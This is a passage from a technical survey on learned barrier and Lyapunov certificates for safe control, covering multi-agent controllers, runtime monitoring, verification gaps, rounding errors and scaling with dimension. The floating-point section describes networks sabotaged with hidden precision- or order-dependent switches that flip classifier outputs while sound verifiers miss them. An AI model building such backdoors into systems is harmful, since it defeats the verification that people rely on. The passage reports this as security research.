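Research on large groups of robots has gone furthest without proofs. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, introduced the first framework for learning decentralised controllers and barrier functions jointly. Each agent i has a barrier function B_i that depends only on its own state and those of the neighbours it observes. If every B_i satisfies its conditions, the largest of them acts as a barrier function for the whole group, so no central controller is needed. The networks take the maximum of each feature across the neighbours, so they accept any number of neighbours and their output does not depend on the neighbours' order. This allowed Qin and colleagues to train with eight agents and test with up to 1,024.

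In two simulated environments with 1,024 drones, each drone kept a safe distance from the others for an average of 99.56% of the time in one and 99.46% in the other. These rates include a runtime correction that adjusts the input with a few gradient steps whenever the learned barrier inequality fails at the current state. Without the correction, the rates were 97.41% and 97.27%. At 99.56%, an average of about 4.5 drones are too close to another one at any given moment.

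Qin and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that a random trajectory violates the barrier conditions, which is more relevant to safety than the share of violating states. The bound applies to trajectories from the training distribution, but deploying a new controller changes which trajectories occur. They therefore collect new data with the current controller after each update. They argue that the mismatch becomes negligible once training settles, but leave a systematic analysis to future work. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a numerical failure rate.

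*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single barrier function can certify a group of agents of any size. A neighbour's influence on the function's value must fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so that the value does not jump when an agent enters that range. The theorem assumes that the barrier function is valid, but nobody verified the trained network. Zhang and colleagues call such verification "difficult, if not impossible".

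Much of GCBF+'s improvement over earlier work seems to come from better training data. A fast-moving drone that has not yet collided may already be unable to stop in time, so no valid barrier function can match labels that mark every collision-free state as safe. For all but the simplest dynamics, GCBF+ labels a state as safe only if the current controller avoids collisions for the next 32 time steps. When Zhang and colleagues cut this to four steps in one environment, the safety rate dropped.

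After training on eight agents, GCBF+ kept the safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. This rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run, so it is not comparable with the 2021 figures. If every agent collided once and spent 0.44% of the time too close to another agent, the safety rate would be 99.56% by the 2021 measure and zero by the GCBF+ measure.

Crowding and dynamics probably matter more than the number of agents. In tests with 1,024 agents, 128 obstacles and linear dynamics, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision. These tests had about one agent per unit area in two dimensions and 0.6 per unit volume in three, close to the training densities of 0.5 and 1. The tests without obstacles had up to 16 agents per unit and included harder, nonlinear dynamics.

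Zhang and colleagues also flew six real drones, which exchanged positions in 32 trials without a collision. If the trials were independent, the chance of a collision is below about 9% per trial, with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the controller works outside simulation, but far from enough for a safety-critical product.

Formal verification is sometimes possible even with a large number of agents. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) criticise the graph-based approach for its lack of verification. They give each agent its own certificate functions, which depend only on its neighbourhood, and train them with counterexamples from a verifier. They then transfer the controllers and certificates from a small system to larger ones made of the same kinds of parts.

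### Repairing the networks from observed violations

If the dynamics are unknown, a verifier has no formula to check, but an engineer can still run the system or a simulator and watch for violations. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses this kind of monitoring to repair an already trained controller and barrier function. The method resembles the counterexample-guided loop, with a monitor in place of the verifier.

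The monitor checks the state at short intervals and flags any state that is unsafe or violates a barrier condition. It estimates the Lie derivative of B as the change in B between two observations divided by the time between them, with an error that shrinks in proportion to that time. A second, predictive monitor uses a limit on the system's acceleration to estimate how soon a violation could occur, so it can flag states before one does. The learner then retrains both networks on the flagged states.

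Yu and colleagues tested this on a delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others, which follow fixed routes. They monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and measured the result over 50 further runs. For comparison, they also retrained on data from a simple monitor that flags only unsafe states.

| States used for retraining | Number of states | Time outside the unsafe set (%) | Time with B ≤ 0 (%) | Time the barrier inequality holds (%) |
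|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | | 93.99 | 87.03 | 45.38 |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61 | | |
| Unsafe states and barrier violations | 548 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 90.66 |
| Predicted violations | 1,000 | 99.09 | 100.00 | 91.67 |

Monitoring the barrier conditions cut the time in the unsafe set from about 6% to 0.9%. The simple monitor cut it only to 3.4%, even though it supplied more states. With a stricter setting, the predictive monitor achieved 99.06% with only 146 states. An invalid barrier function can thus be a useful training signal, probably because it marks the states that lead to a collision as well as the collision itself.

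But the repaired function is still not a certificate, because the barrier inequality fails more than 8% of the time even on the test runs. More seriously, the table shows that after repair the drone always had B ≤ 0, yet it spent almost 1% of its time in the unsafe set, where a barrier function must be positive. Checking the sign of B would therefore have missed those collisions.

Yu and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee correctness and that a repaired controller could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend starting from a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time. The loop ends when the monitor finds no more violations, which shows only that the observed runs had none.

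### Checking the certificate while the system runs

A runtime check can also include a proof if the proof covers only the near future. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) argue in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that verifying the whole domain is wasteful because the system visits only a tiny part of it. If a proof needs ten grid points along each axis, a domain with six state variables needs a million points, while a single trajectory needs about ten.

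The future trajectory is uncertain, so the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its inputs. It then verifies the certificate over that region and raises a warning if the check fails. The monitor needs a model of the dynamics but no access to the controller, which can be a network of any size. Each check has to finish before the next observation, and its result must remain valid while the following check runs. The region therefore has to cover every state reachable within two observation intervals plus the time a backup controller needs to take over.

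Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and ReLU barrier functions of several sizes. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the SEEV verifier had not finished a full check after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the control interval of 100 milliseconds. It raised a warning in five of 323 runs with a lookahead of 40 steps, and in 164 with a lookahead of 200 steps.

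SEEV had rejected another network, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, in six seconds. Even with this invalid certificate, 142 of the 323 runs passed the check at 200 steps. A certificate that fails somewhere in the domain can still be valid along a particular run, but full verification would reject it.

The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, but Henzinger and colleagues report only average check times. Checks take longest near the boundary of the certified region, where the monitor has to examine more pieces of the ReLU network and the system has the least time to react. They acknowledge that a backup controller may not always prevent a violation there. The monitor also needs a safe backup to hand over to, and it can raise false alarms because the region includes states that the system will never reach. In the satellite test, a longer lookahead gave earlier warnings but enlarged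 the region, making false alarms more likely.

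## What zero training loss and a passed check leave unproved

Zero training loss shows only that the barrier conditions hold at the training points, and they may fail at other states. A verifier can prove that they hold at every state in the domain, but its proof assumes particular equations, a particular domain and, usually, exact arithmetic. The guarantee may fail on a real machine that does not match these assumptions.

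### Between the samples

Take a system with two state variables, ẋ = x + u and ẏ = 0, on the domain |x| ≤ 3, |y| ≤ 1. Trajectories start where |x| ≤ 1/2, and every state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. Under the controller u = −2x, the function B = x² − 1 is a certificate, with Ḃ = −2 on its zero level. Now add a narrow bump to the controller, using three ReLU neurons:

b(y) = 750 · [ReLU(y − 0.001) − 2 ReLU(y − 0.005) + ReLU(y − 0.009)].

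The bump b(y) rises from 0 at y = 0.001 to 3 at y = 0.005, returns to 0 at y = 0.009 and is zero everywhere else. On a training grid with spacing 0.01 that includes y = 0, it is zero at every sample. The sampled loss is therefore zero for both u = −2x and u = −2x + b(y), even with a tolerance of ε₃ = 1.

But at the state (1, 0.005), Ḃ = 2 · (−1 + 3) = 4. The trajectory from (0, 0.005) follows x(t) = 3(1 − e^(−t)), crosses the zero level after 0.41 time units and reaches the unsafe set after 1.1. About one starting state in 750 leads there. The controller needs only five hidden neurons, as many as the car's controller has. Zero loss does not rule out such a steep bump, although gradient descent is unlikely to produce one because it would not lower the loss.

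Ruling it out takes a limit on how fast Ḃ can change. Suppose Ḃ has Lipschitz constant L, so that its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Divide the domain into cubes of side h and place a sample at the centre of each. Every state is then within half a cube's diagonal, h√n/2, of a sample. If Ḃ ≤ −m at every sample, then at every state

Ḃ(x) ≤ −m + L · h · √n/2.

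A margin m of at least L · h · √n/2 therefore guarantees Ḃ ≤ 0, and any larger margin guarantees Ḃ < 0. With L = 10 and h = 0.01 on [−1, 1]ⁿ, the required margin grows only from 0.071 for n = 2 to 0.12 for n = 6, but the number of samples grows from 40,000 to 6.4 × 10¹³. In the bump example, Ḃ has a slope of 1,500 in the y direction at x = 1, so the required margin is above 10. The samples there have a margin of only 2, so the test correctly rejects the controller.

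L must be a guaranteed upper bound. The product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector) is such a bound for the output of a ReLU or tanh network, but it is often far too large. The Lie derivative also needs a bound on how fast the gradient changes, and a ReLU barrier has none because its gradient jumps. Discrete time is easier because the condition compares only values of B. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* reduces the discrete-time conditions to a finite grid, assuming that the dynamics, controller and certificate are all Lipschitz. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses enough random samples that, with high confidence, they leave no large gaps. It first estimates the Lipschitz constants, and an estimate that is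 too low would undermine the guarantee.

Checking some systems doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. If B and the closed-loop map F never decrease when a coordinate increases, then over a cell B(F(x)) is largest at the top corner and B(x) is smallest at the bottom corner. Comparing those two values can prove the discrete-time condition for the whole cell, without a formula for F. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotonicity to build certificates from finitely many samples. But feedback often destroys monotonicity. For instance, when the car's distance error rises, the controller has to lower the angle error.

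Verifiers and sound losses also rule out violations between sample points, because they bound the conditions over whole cells. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, even a cell that only partly overlaps the initial or unsafe set must satisfy that set's condition throughout. Statistical guarantees limit how much of the domain such violations can occupy but do not rule them out.

### On the zero level

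Zhao and colleagues penalize Ḃ only at samples in the belt |B| ≤ 0.01. If no samples fall in the belt, this penalty is zero whatever the system does.

For example, suppose the controller is switched off in the one-dimensional system, so that ẋ = x and every trajectory except the one at zero diverges. The initial set is still |x| ≤ 1/2 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2. Let B = x² − 1.025², with samples at multiples of 0.05. The samples nearest the zero level are x = ±1, where B is −0.051, and x = ±1.05, where B is 0.052, so no sample is in the belt. The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets also hold comfortably, so the total loss is zero. Yet Ḃ = 2x² is positive everywhere except at the origin. Raising ε₃ does not help, because it affects only samples inside the belt.

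The Lipschitz argument also gives the required belt width. Every state with B = 0 has a sample within h√n/2, and if B has Lipschitz constant L_B, |B| at that sample is at most L_B · h · √n/2. A belt of this width therefore includes a sample near every point of the zero level. If Ḃ also has the margin derived above at every sample in the belt, the grid check proves the third barrier condition. In the example, L_B is 2.1 between the two samples, so the belt must extend to |B| ≤ 0.0525. It then includes both samples, and the penalty is at least 2 at each.

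On the car's training grid, half the diagonal of a cell is about 0.025. If B has slope 1, the belt must therefore be at least 2.5 times as wide as the first one Zhao and colleagues used. L_B also changes with every update of the weights, so a belt that is wide enough at the start of training may be too narrow later. A verifier avoids this problem by searching for the zero level itself. A sound loss that encloses the zero level in cells also avoids it.

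### At the edge of the domain

A correct proof of all three conditions covers only trajectories that stay in the domain. One example is the rotation ẋ = −y, ẏ = x on the domain 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 3, |y| ≤ 3, where the initial set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (2, 0) and the unsafe set is a disc of the same radius around (1.4, −1.4). The function B = −y − 0.7 is at most −0.2 on the initial set and at least 0.2 on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative is −x, which is at most −0.5 in the domain, so B is a strict barrier certificate.

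The trajectory from (2, 0) nevertheless reaches the unsafe disc after about 5.2 time units. It moves anticlockwise and leaves the domain near (0.5, 1.94), where B is about −2.6. It then circles outside the domain and re-enters from below, where B is positive. The zero level of B inside the domain blocks only trajectories that stay in the domain.

The usual remedy is to mark a shell just inside the domain's boundary as unsafe, like the frame in the car example. A continuous trajectory would have to enter this shell before leaving the domain. All five of Zhao and colleagues' systems have one. Checking that B is positive on the domain's boundary is also enough, because a continuous trajectory can't leave without crossing the boundary. In the rotation example, B fails this extra check, as it should.

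In discrete time, checking a thin shell is not enough, because the state can jump over it. The verifier should check that F(x) lies in the domain whenever x is in the domain and B(x) ≤ 0. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that the next state always stays in the domain, the square |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 2. This assumption fails in their main example, where the trajectory from (1.5, −1), a corner of the initial set, leaves the square on the eleventh step. The trajectory then moves further away and never meets the unsafe set, but the certificate does not prove that.

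### Between control steps

The continuous-time theorem assumes that the input follows the state at every instant. A digital controller measures the state once per period T and holds its input constant in between. For ẋ = x + u with u = −2x, x² − 1 is a valid continuous-time certificate, but holding the input turns the state x into (2 − e^T)x after one period. The region |x| ≤ 1 then stays invariant only if T is at most ln 3, about 1.1. With T = 1.2, each period multiplies the state by −1.32, and a trajectory from x = 0.5 reaches the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2 after five periods.

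An extra margin can cover the time between measurements. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) uses a formula from earlier work, which in the notation used here is

Ḃ(x, u) ≤ α(−B(x)) − l · v · T.

Here v is the system's top speed, so the state moves by at most vT during a period. The constant l limits how much the gap between the two sides of the inequality can change per unit of distance. In the example, with α(r) = 2r, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 2, l = 12 and v = 3. The controller u = −2x satisfies the original inequality with a margin of exactly 2 at every state, so the proof covers periods up to 2/36, or about 0.056, which is about one-twentieth of the true limit.

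Other methods replace this worst-case estimate. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) expands the barrier condition to second order over the sampling period. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a condition similar to the discrete-time one and proves safety at all times, including between measurements. Both methods are for control barrier functions, so an engineer would have to adapt them to a jointly trained controller that runs without a filter.

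A discrete-time certificate has the opposite problem, because it covers only the states at the time steps. Sampling the rotation from the last example every 2π time units always gives the state (2, 0), even though the trajectory passes through the unsafe disc on every turn.

### In the arithmetic

Verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of addition can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512, but starting with 2²⁴, then adding the ones one at a time, then −2²⁴ gives 0, because each one is rounded away. Hardware, software libraries and even the number of inputs processed at once can change the order.

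Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, so their ranges contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these ranges may still miss the result that a deployed network computes. They built a sum with this problem into a handwritten-digit classifier, as a hidden switch for changing its answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

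Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including several based on β-CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed both the switch that depended on precision and the hardest of the switches that depended on the order of operations. That hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but a guarantee for all environments would have to cover it. An earlier attack, which exploits rounding inside the verifier, misled three of the eight configurations for which they report a result. All three rely on numerical optimisation.

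These networks are sabotaged, so the results are weak evidence about a controller that an engineer trains in-house. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared ordinary and manipulated image classifiers. For ordinary 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only for tiny input changes, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and his search of the test images found none for changes of standard size. He then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Test accuracy barely changed, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images had false certificates. For a network trained on colour photographs, a similar change invalidated at least 7.9% of the certificates.

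For an ordinary controller, a margin of 0.01 in the Lie derivative should far exceed the rounding error. The spacecraft certificate of Mandal and colleagues has a much smaller margin, because V has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, about the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. The flight computer does not have to evaluate V, but rounding in the thrust command slightly changes the next state, and where V is steep, that could change V by more than the margin.

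For classifiers, Murray also offers a remedy. He bounds how far rounding can move a network's output anywhere in a region and adds this bound to the margin that the certificate must have. The theory is machine-checked, but the program that applies it is not. The theory covers ReLU networks but not those that use tanh or sigmoid, because the computed values of these functions are also rounded. A similar bound for a ReLU controller would give the verifier a guaranteed limit on the error in the control input to account for.

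*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the proof itself. A language model proposes a certificate as a formula and, where needed, a controller. SMT solvers then try to prove the conditions. A language model writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, for conditions that the solvers do not settle or that the system sends directly to Lean. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety. Such a proof would have exposed the mistake in the 2004 barrier theorem.

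In one example, B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 and the dynamics contain a cosine on an unbounded domain. dReal needs a bounded domain, so cvc5 was the only applicable solver, and it timed out after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof that Ḃ ≤ −0.3 on the unit circle.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems. Cao and colleagues also ran five existing tools on the systems each supports. These tools certified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of the certificates passed the exact conditions. Eight of the 19 came from Fossil 2.0, and five of those passed. Of the eight certificates that did not pass, four were inconclusive under dReal's tolerance, so not passing does not show that a certificate is wrong.

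LLM2Cert only partly closes the gap. SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions for its 81 certificates, so most of the proof still relies on large programs whose answers Lean does not check. The certificates are short formulas, and the experiments do not show that Lean could handle a neural barrier function. The proofs also use real numbers, so they do not account for rounding in the deployed controller. For its safety tasks, LLM2Cert proves only that trajectories avoid the unsafe set while they stay in the domain.

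### In the model

The equations themselves only approximate the machine. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, allow for this in discrete time by strengthening the reach-while-avoid certificate. V must fall by at least ε from x to every state within a distance δ of the predicted next state F(x), rather than to F(x) alone. If the model's error never exceeds δ, the real system still reaches the goal safely.

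If V has Lipschitz constant L, perturbing the next state by δ raises V there by at most Lδ, so a certificate that falls by ε at the predicted state still decreases for any δ below ε/L. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to increase the tolerated δ during training: limiting the product of the layers' spectral norms, adding Lδ to the required decrease, and searching for the worst perturbation at each sample. They trained the controller and certificate together in a counterexample-guided loop, then used Marabou to find the largest δ for which it could prove the conditions. They also ran simulations in which an adversary perturbed every step.

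| Training method | Pendulum: certified δ | Pendulum: success at δ = 0.01 | Docking: certified δ | Docking: success at δ = 0.03 | Docking: success at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% |
| Larger required decrease | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% |
| Worst-case perturbations | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% |

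Limiting the Lipschitz constant gave the largest certified δ on both problems, 5.6 times the standard δ for the pendulum and 1.8 times for docking. The docking task, which Mandal and colleagues also used, has a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second near the target, so a δ of 0.0172 allows a velocity error of about 9% of that limit at every step. Training on worst-case perturbations worked well for the pendulum but failed for docking at perturbations larger than those used in training.

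Random tests would have missed these differences. With uniformly random perturbations of up to 0.05, all the controllers succeeded in every run, including the standard pendulum controller, which succeeded only 41% of the time against adversarial perturbations of 0.008.

The certified values depend on Marabou's check rather than the formula ε/L, which guarantees only about 0.0012 for the pendulum and 0.005 for docking. Wang and colleagues also use the same filtering as Mandal and colleagues, which makes V jump near the edges of the goal and unsafe sets. V has no Lipschitz constant there, so the formula fails.

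Wang and colleagues leave errors in the measurements and in the controller's output to future work. The certificate can partly cover these errors if they are converted into an error in the next state. If an input error of r moves the next state by at most Kr, the certificate covers it as long as Kr plus the model error is below δ. Rounding errors of around 10⁻⁶ would take up little of the certified δ unless K is very large.

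When the equations are unknown, the engineer has to infer them first. Wooding and colleagues assume the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin² x₁, with unknown weights. They recover the weights from a single recorded trajectory and give the resulting model to dReal. The data must be free of noise and varied enough to determine every weight, and the list of functions must include every term in the true dynamics.

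If the model lacks a term of the true system, the proof can be invalid even when the model fits the data exactly. Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.1x² + 0.1x³, the model can use only the terms x and x², and the recorded states are 1, 0.7 and 0.4333. The model x⁺ = 0.43x + 0.27x² fits both transitions exactly. It maps every state between 0 and 2 to at most 1.94, so x − 2 passes the barrier check. But the true system moves the state 2 to 2.2. Recording the next state could reveal the error, because the model predicts 0.237 and the true value is 0.244.

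Wooding and colleagues also relax the barrier condition. In their main example, the barrier function B may rise by up to 0.1 in one step as long as it is no higher after two steps than before them, and B must exceed 0.1 on the unsafe set. A network with four hidden neurons passed after one round of counterexamples, but the same function failed the ordinary one-step condition.

The unsafe set can also change after deployment. If a new obstacle appears where B ≤ 0, the certificate no longer proves safety, even if the equations are exact. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* draws a box around the obstacle and looks for a new certificate inside it, changing the controller there only if necessary. The old controller and certificate still apply elsewhere, and additional checks on the states that enter and leave the box ensure that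 the two certificates are compatible. The paper reports that in tests on four systems with five new obstacles, repair succeeded in every case, within tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch usually failed. The repaired controllers' reward was 16.2% lower on average. Until the repair finishes, the system has no certificate that accounts for the new obstacle, so it has to stop or rely on a backup controller.

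## How the cost grows with the dimension of the system

A proof that covers every state in a region depends for its cost on four things: the number of state variables, the size of the networks, the difficulty of the dynamics and the size of the region. Suppose the region has width W along each of n axes, and the bounds are tight enough only on cells of width h. A uniform grid then needs

(W/h)ⁿ

cells. Larger networks make each cell more expensive to bound, although bound propagation has reduced this cost considerably, as Vertovec and colleagues found. Large networks and strongly nonlinear dynamics also tend to loosen the bounds, so h has to shrink. Because the number of state variables is the exponent, it magnifies the effect of the rest. Halving h, or doubling W, multiplies the number of cells by 4 for two state variables and by 512 for nine.

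### Covering the domain or only the zero level

With ten cells per axis, a grid has 100 cells for two state variables, 100,000 for five and a trillion for 12. Methods that store a value for every cell therefore become impractical at fairly low dimensions. For example, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) omitted a Hamilton–Jacobi method, which finds safe sets by dynamic programming, from its quadrotor test because the method does not scale to 12 state variables.

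The strict barrier theorem restricts the Lie derivative only where B = 0, and this zero level has one dimension fewer than the domain. If it is flat and perpendicular to an axis, it passes through 10ⁿ⁻¹ of the 10ⁿ cells, which reduces the number of cells to check by a factor of ten, the same as removing one state variable. The reduction can be much smaller if the zero level encloses a region. If it runs through the outermost layer of the grid on all sides, it passes through 36% of the cells for two state variables, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

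Branch and bound needs fewer cells than a uniform grid because it leaves cells large wherever the bounds are already good enough. Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe their sound loss as having polynomial complexity, but their formula for the time per training step includes the number of cells on the zero level as a parameter, and that number can grow exponentially with n.

### From two to five state variables

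The cleanest measurements come from *Training with Hard Constraints*, which used its bound-based loss to certify one family of linear systems with noise proportional to the state. Every system had the controller u = −x and a required probability of 0.95 of reaching the goal safely. The results are averages over five runs.

| State variables | Neurons in the certificate's hidden layers | Cells | Time (s) |
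|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64, 64 | 607 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 64, 64 | 7,319 | 640 |
| 4 | 64, 16 | 61,228 | 4,241 |
| 5 | 64, 16 | 342,208 | 114,282 |

Adding three state variables multiplied the number of cells by about 560 and the training time by about 8,200. If a sixth variable raised the time by the same factor as the fifth did, training would take over a month. The method that trains on samples and then verifies ran out of memory at three variables, with 434,186 cells. Scenario optimisation handles ten variables in a minute and a half, but it allows a small set of states to violate the conditions.

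The difficulty of the dynamics hardly changes along this series. In every dimension, the squared distance from the origin falls on average at a rate of 2.96 times its current value. However, the certificate network shrinks at four variables, and the block of unsafe states falls from 10% of the domain's volume to 0.01%. Both changes should make the larger problems easier, so the table may understate the effect of dimension.

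Splitting cells selectively slowed the growth. The two-variable run used as many cells as a uniform grid with about 25 per axis, and the five-variable run used as many as a grid with about 13. At 25 per axis, a five-variable grid would have nearly ten million cells. However, the expected-decrease condition applies throughout the domain outside the goal and unsafe sets, so this method cannot limit its checks to a zero level set.

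Difficult dynamics can lengthen training as much as extra variables do. The XV-15 aircraft system has only three state variables, but training took 128 times as long as for the three-variable linear system and 19 times as long as for the four-variable one. Part of the difference may come from training a controller along with the barrier certificate for the XV-15.

### Nine state variables in about a second

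Kranzlmüller and colleagues' results appear to contradict this series. The table compares their sound loss with Fossil and with PRoTECT, which uses sum-of-squares programming and handles only polynomial dynamics. The times are averages over ten runs.

| System | State variables | Sound loss (s) | Fossil (s) | Fossil's success rate | Fossil's average rounds | PRoTECT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
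| Linear chain | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 100% | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Linear chain | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 70% | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Linear chain | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 | 80% | 17.4 | 67.8 |
| Coupled oscillators | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | not applicable |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100% | 1.0 | not applicable |
| Coupled oscillators | 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | not applicable |
| Coupled oscillators | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.0 | not applicable |

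The time for the sound loss barely depends on the number of variables, and the eight-variable chain took less time than the six-variable one. The slowest of the 13 benchmarks for this method took 19 seconds and had only two state variables.

The nine-variable system is easy enough to certify by hand. All its variables lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and the first three equations are

ẋ₁ = 1 + (x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ + 2x₅ + x₆)/100,
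ẋ₂ = x₃,
ẋ₃ = −10 sin x₂ − x₂.

The other six variables form three more pairs like x₂ and x₃. In the initial set, x₁ lies between −0.3 and 0 and the others between −0.2 and 0.3. In the unsafe set, x₁ lies between −0.2 and −0.15 and the others between −0.3 and −0.25. Take

B = −x₁ − 3.1x₂ − 0.92.

B is at most 0 on the initial set and at least 0.005 on the unsafe set. Since ẋ₁ is at least 0.976 and x₃ is at least −0.3, the Lie derivative −ẋ₁ − 3.1x₃ is at most −0.046 throughout the domain. So B is a strict barrier certificate, and it depends on only two of the nine variables. The same formula works for every member of this family with up to 23 variables.

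The guarantee also covers each trajectory for at most 0.62 time units, because x₁ rises at a rate of at least 0.976 and its range is only 0.6 wide. The certificate does not cover what happens after the trajectory leaves the domain.

The eight-variable chain reduces to a single dimension. Each of its first seven variables has the next one as its derivative, and the weighted sum

s = 576x₁ + 1824x₂ + 2356x₃ + 1624x₄ + 649x₅ + 151x₆ + 19x₇ + x₈

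obeys ṡ = −s. Every variable is close to 1 in the initial set and close to −2 in the unsafe set, so s is at least 6,480 on the first and at most −12,960 on the second. B = −s − 1000 separates the two sets, and its Lie derivative is −1000 wherever B = 0.

The barrier functions in the table are all linear, so their bounds over a box are exact, and the initial and unsafe sets need no splitting in any dimension. For the zero levels of the nine-variable system and the two larger chains, the program splits along only two axes. Cutting two axes into four parts each gives 16 pieces, while cutting all nine would give 262,144.

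Fossil also solved the nine-variable problem in its first round in all ten runs, which confirms that the problem is easy. On the eight-variable chain, it needed about 17 rounds on average and sometimes failed, even though a linear certificate exists. The sound loss has an advantage on the chain, probably because bounds over whole sets give a learner more information than samples do about the right direction for an eight-dimensional gradient.

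The two sets of results are therefore compatible. If the bounds need splitting along every axis, the number of state variables determines how fast the cost grows, but it doesn't determine how many axes need splitting. A method that certifies a nine-variable system with a flat zero level may fail on a three-variable aircraft model. In their ablation study, Kranzlmüller and colleagues found that the network a problem requires depends more on the problem's dynamics than on its dimension.

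Dimension can make the search harder too. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that joint training from random weights often fails for high-dimensional systems, and starts training from an LQR controller instead. Its largest example is a quadrotor that moves in a plane.

### A chain of certificates for a larger region

If the region is what makes a problem too expensive, an engineer can divide it among several certificates. Mandal and colleagues did this for their docking spacecraft. They build a chain of controller–certificate pairs, starting near the target:

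1. Train and verify a controller π₀ and a reach-while-avoid certificate V₀ that bring the spacecraft from a small starting region to the docking region.
2. Use the states that V₀ has proved safe, those with V₀ ≤ β₀ outside its unsafe set, together with the docking region, as the goal for the next pair.
3. Train and verify π₁ and V₁ for a larger starting region and this larger goal, and continue in the same way.

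During operation, a switching rule finds the first pair in the chain whose starting region contains the current state. It uses that pair's controller until the spacecraft reaches the pair's goal, then switches to the previous pair. The switch works because a reach-while-avoid certificate covers every state with V ≤ β outside the unsafe set, including states outside the starting region. Each phase ends after finitely many steps. Each pair avoids a set that contains all the truly unsafe states, so the whole journey is safe.

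The longest chain has five pairs. Mandal and colleagues ran five independent training loops for each pair and continued from the one that finished first.

| Starting region (m) | Fastest run for this pair (hours) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | 1.0 | 2 of 5 |
| [−5, 5] | 0.8 | 5 of 5 |
| [−7, 7] | 0.7 | 5 of 5 |
| [−9, 9] | 1.0 | 5 of 5 |
| [−11, 11] | 2.1 | 5 of 5 |

The fastest runs took about 5.7 hours in total, or about 29 machine-hours if each loop had its own machine. Single certificates had failed beyond [−3, 3], but [−4, 4] succeeded in all five runs as the second link in a chain. The fastest of these runs took 0.6 hours.

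The main benefit is that the computation for each pair adds up instead of multiplying. However, each check must still cover all four state variables. Each new query also contains the previous certificate network, because that network defines the goal. Mandal and colleagues considered including every earlier safe region in the goal, but then each link would add another network to the query. If every further link extended the region by two metres, as in this chain, reaching the original benchmark's 150 metres would take about 70 more links.

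### Local certificates for connected agents

A platoon of cars or a team of robots has many state variables, but each agent interacts with only a few others. Zhou and colleagues use this structure to avoid a single function of all the variables. Each agent i has a barrier function Bᵢ that depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. With the sign used here, the local functions must satisfy

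Ḃᵢ ≤ Σⱼ μᵢⱼBⱼ, with μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 whenever j ≠ i,

where the sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. A matrix whose entries off the diagonal are all non-negative is a Metzler matrix.

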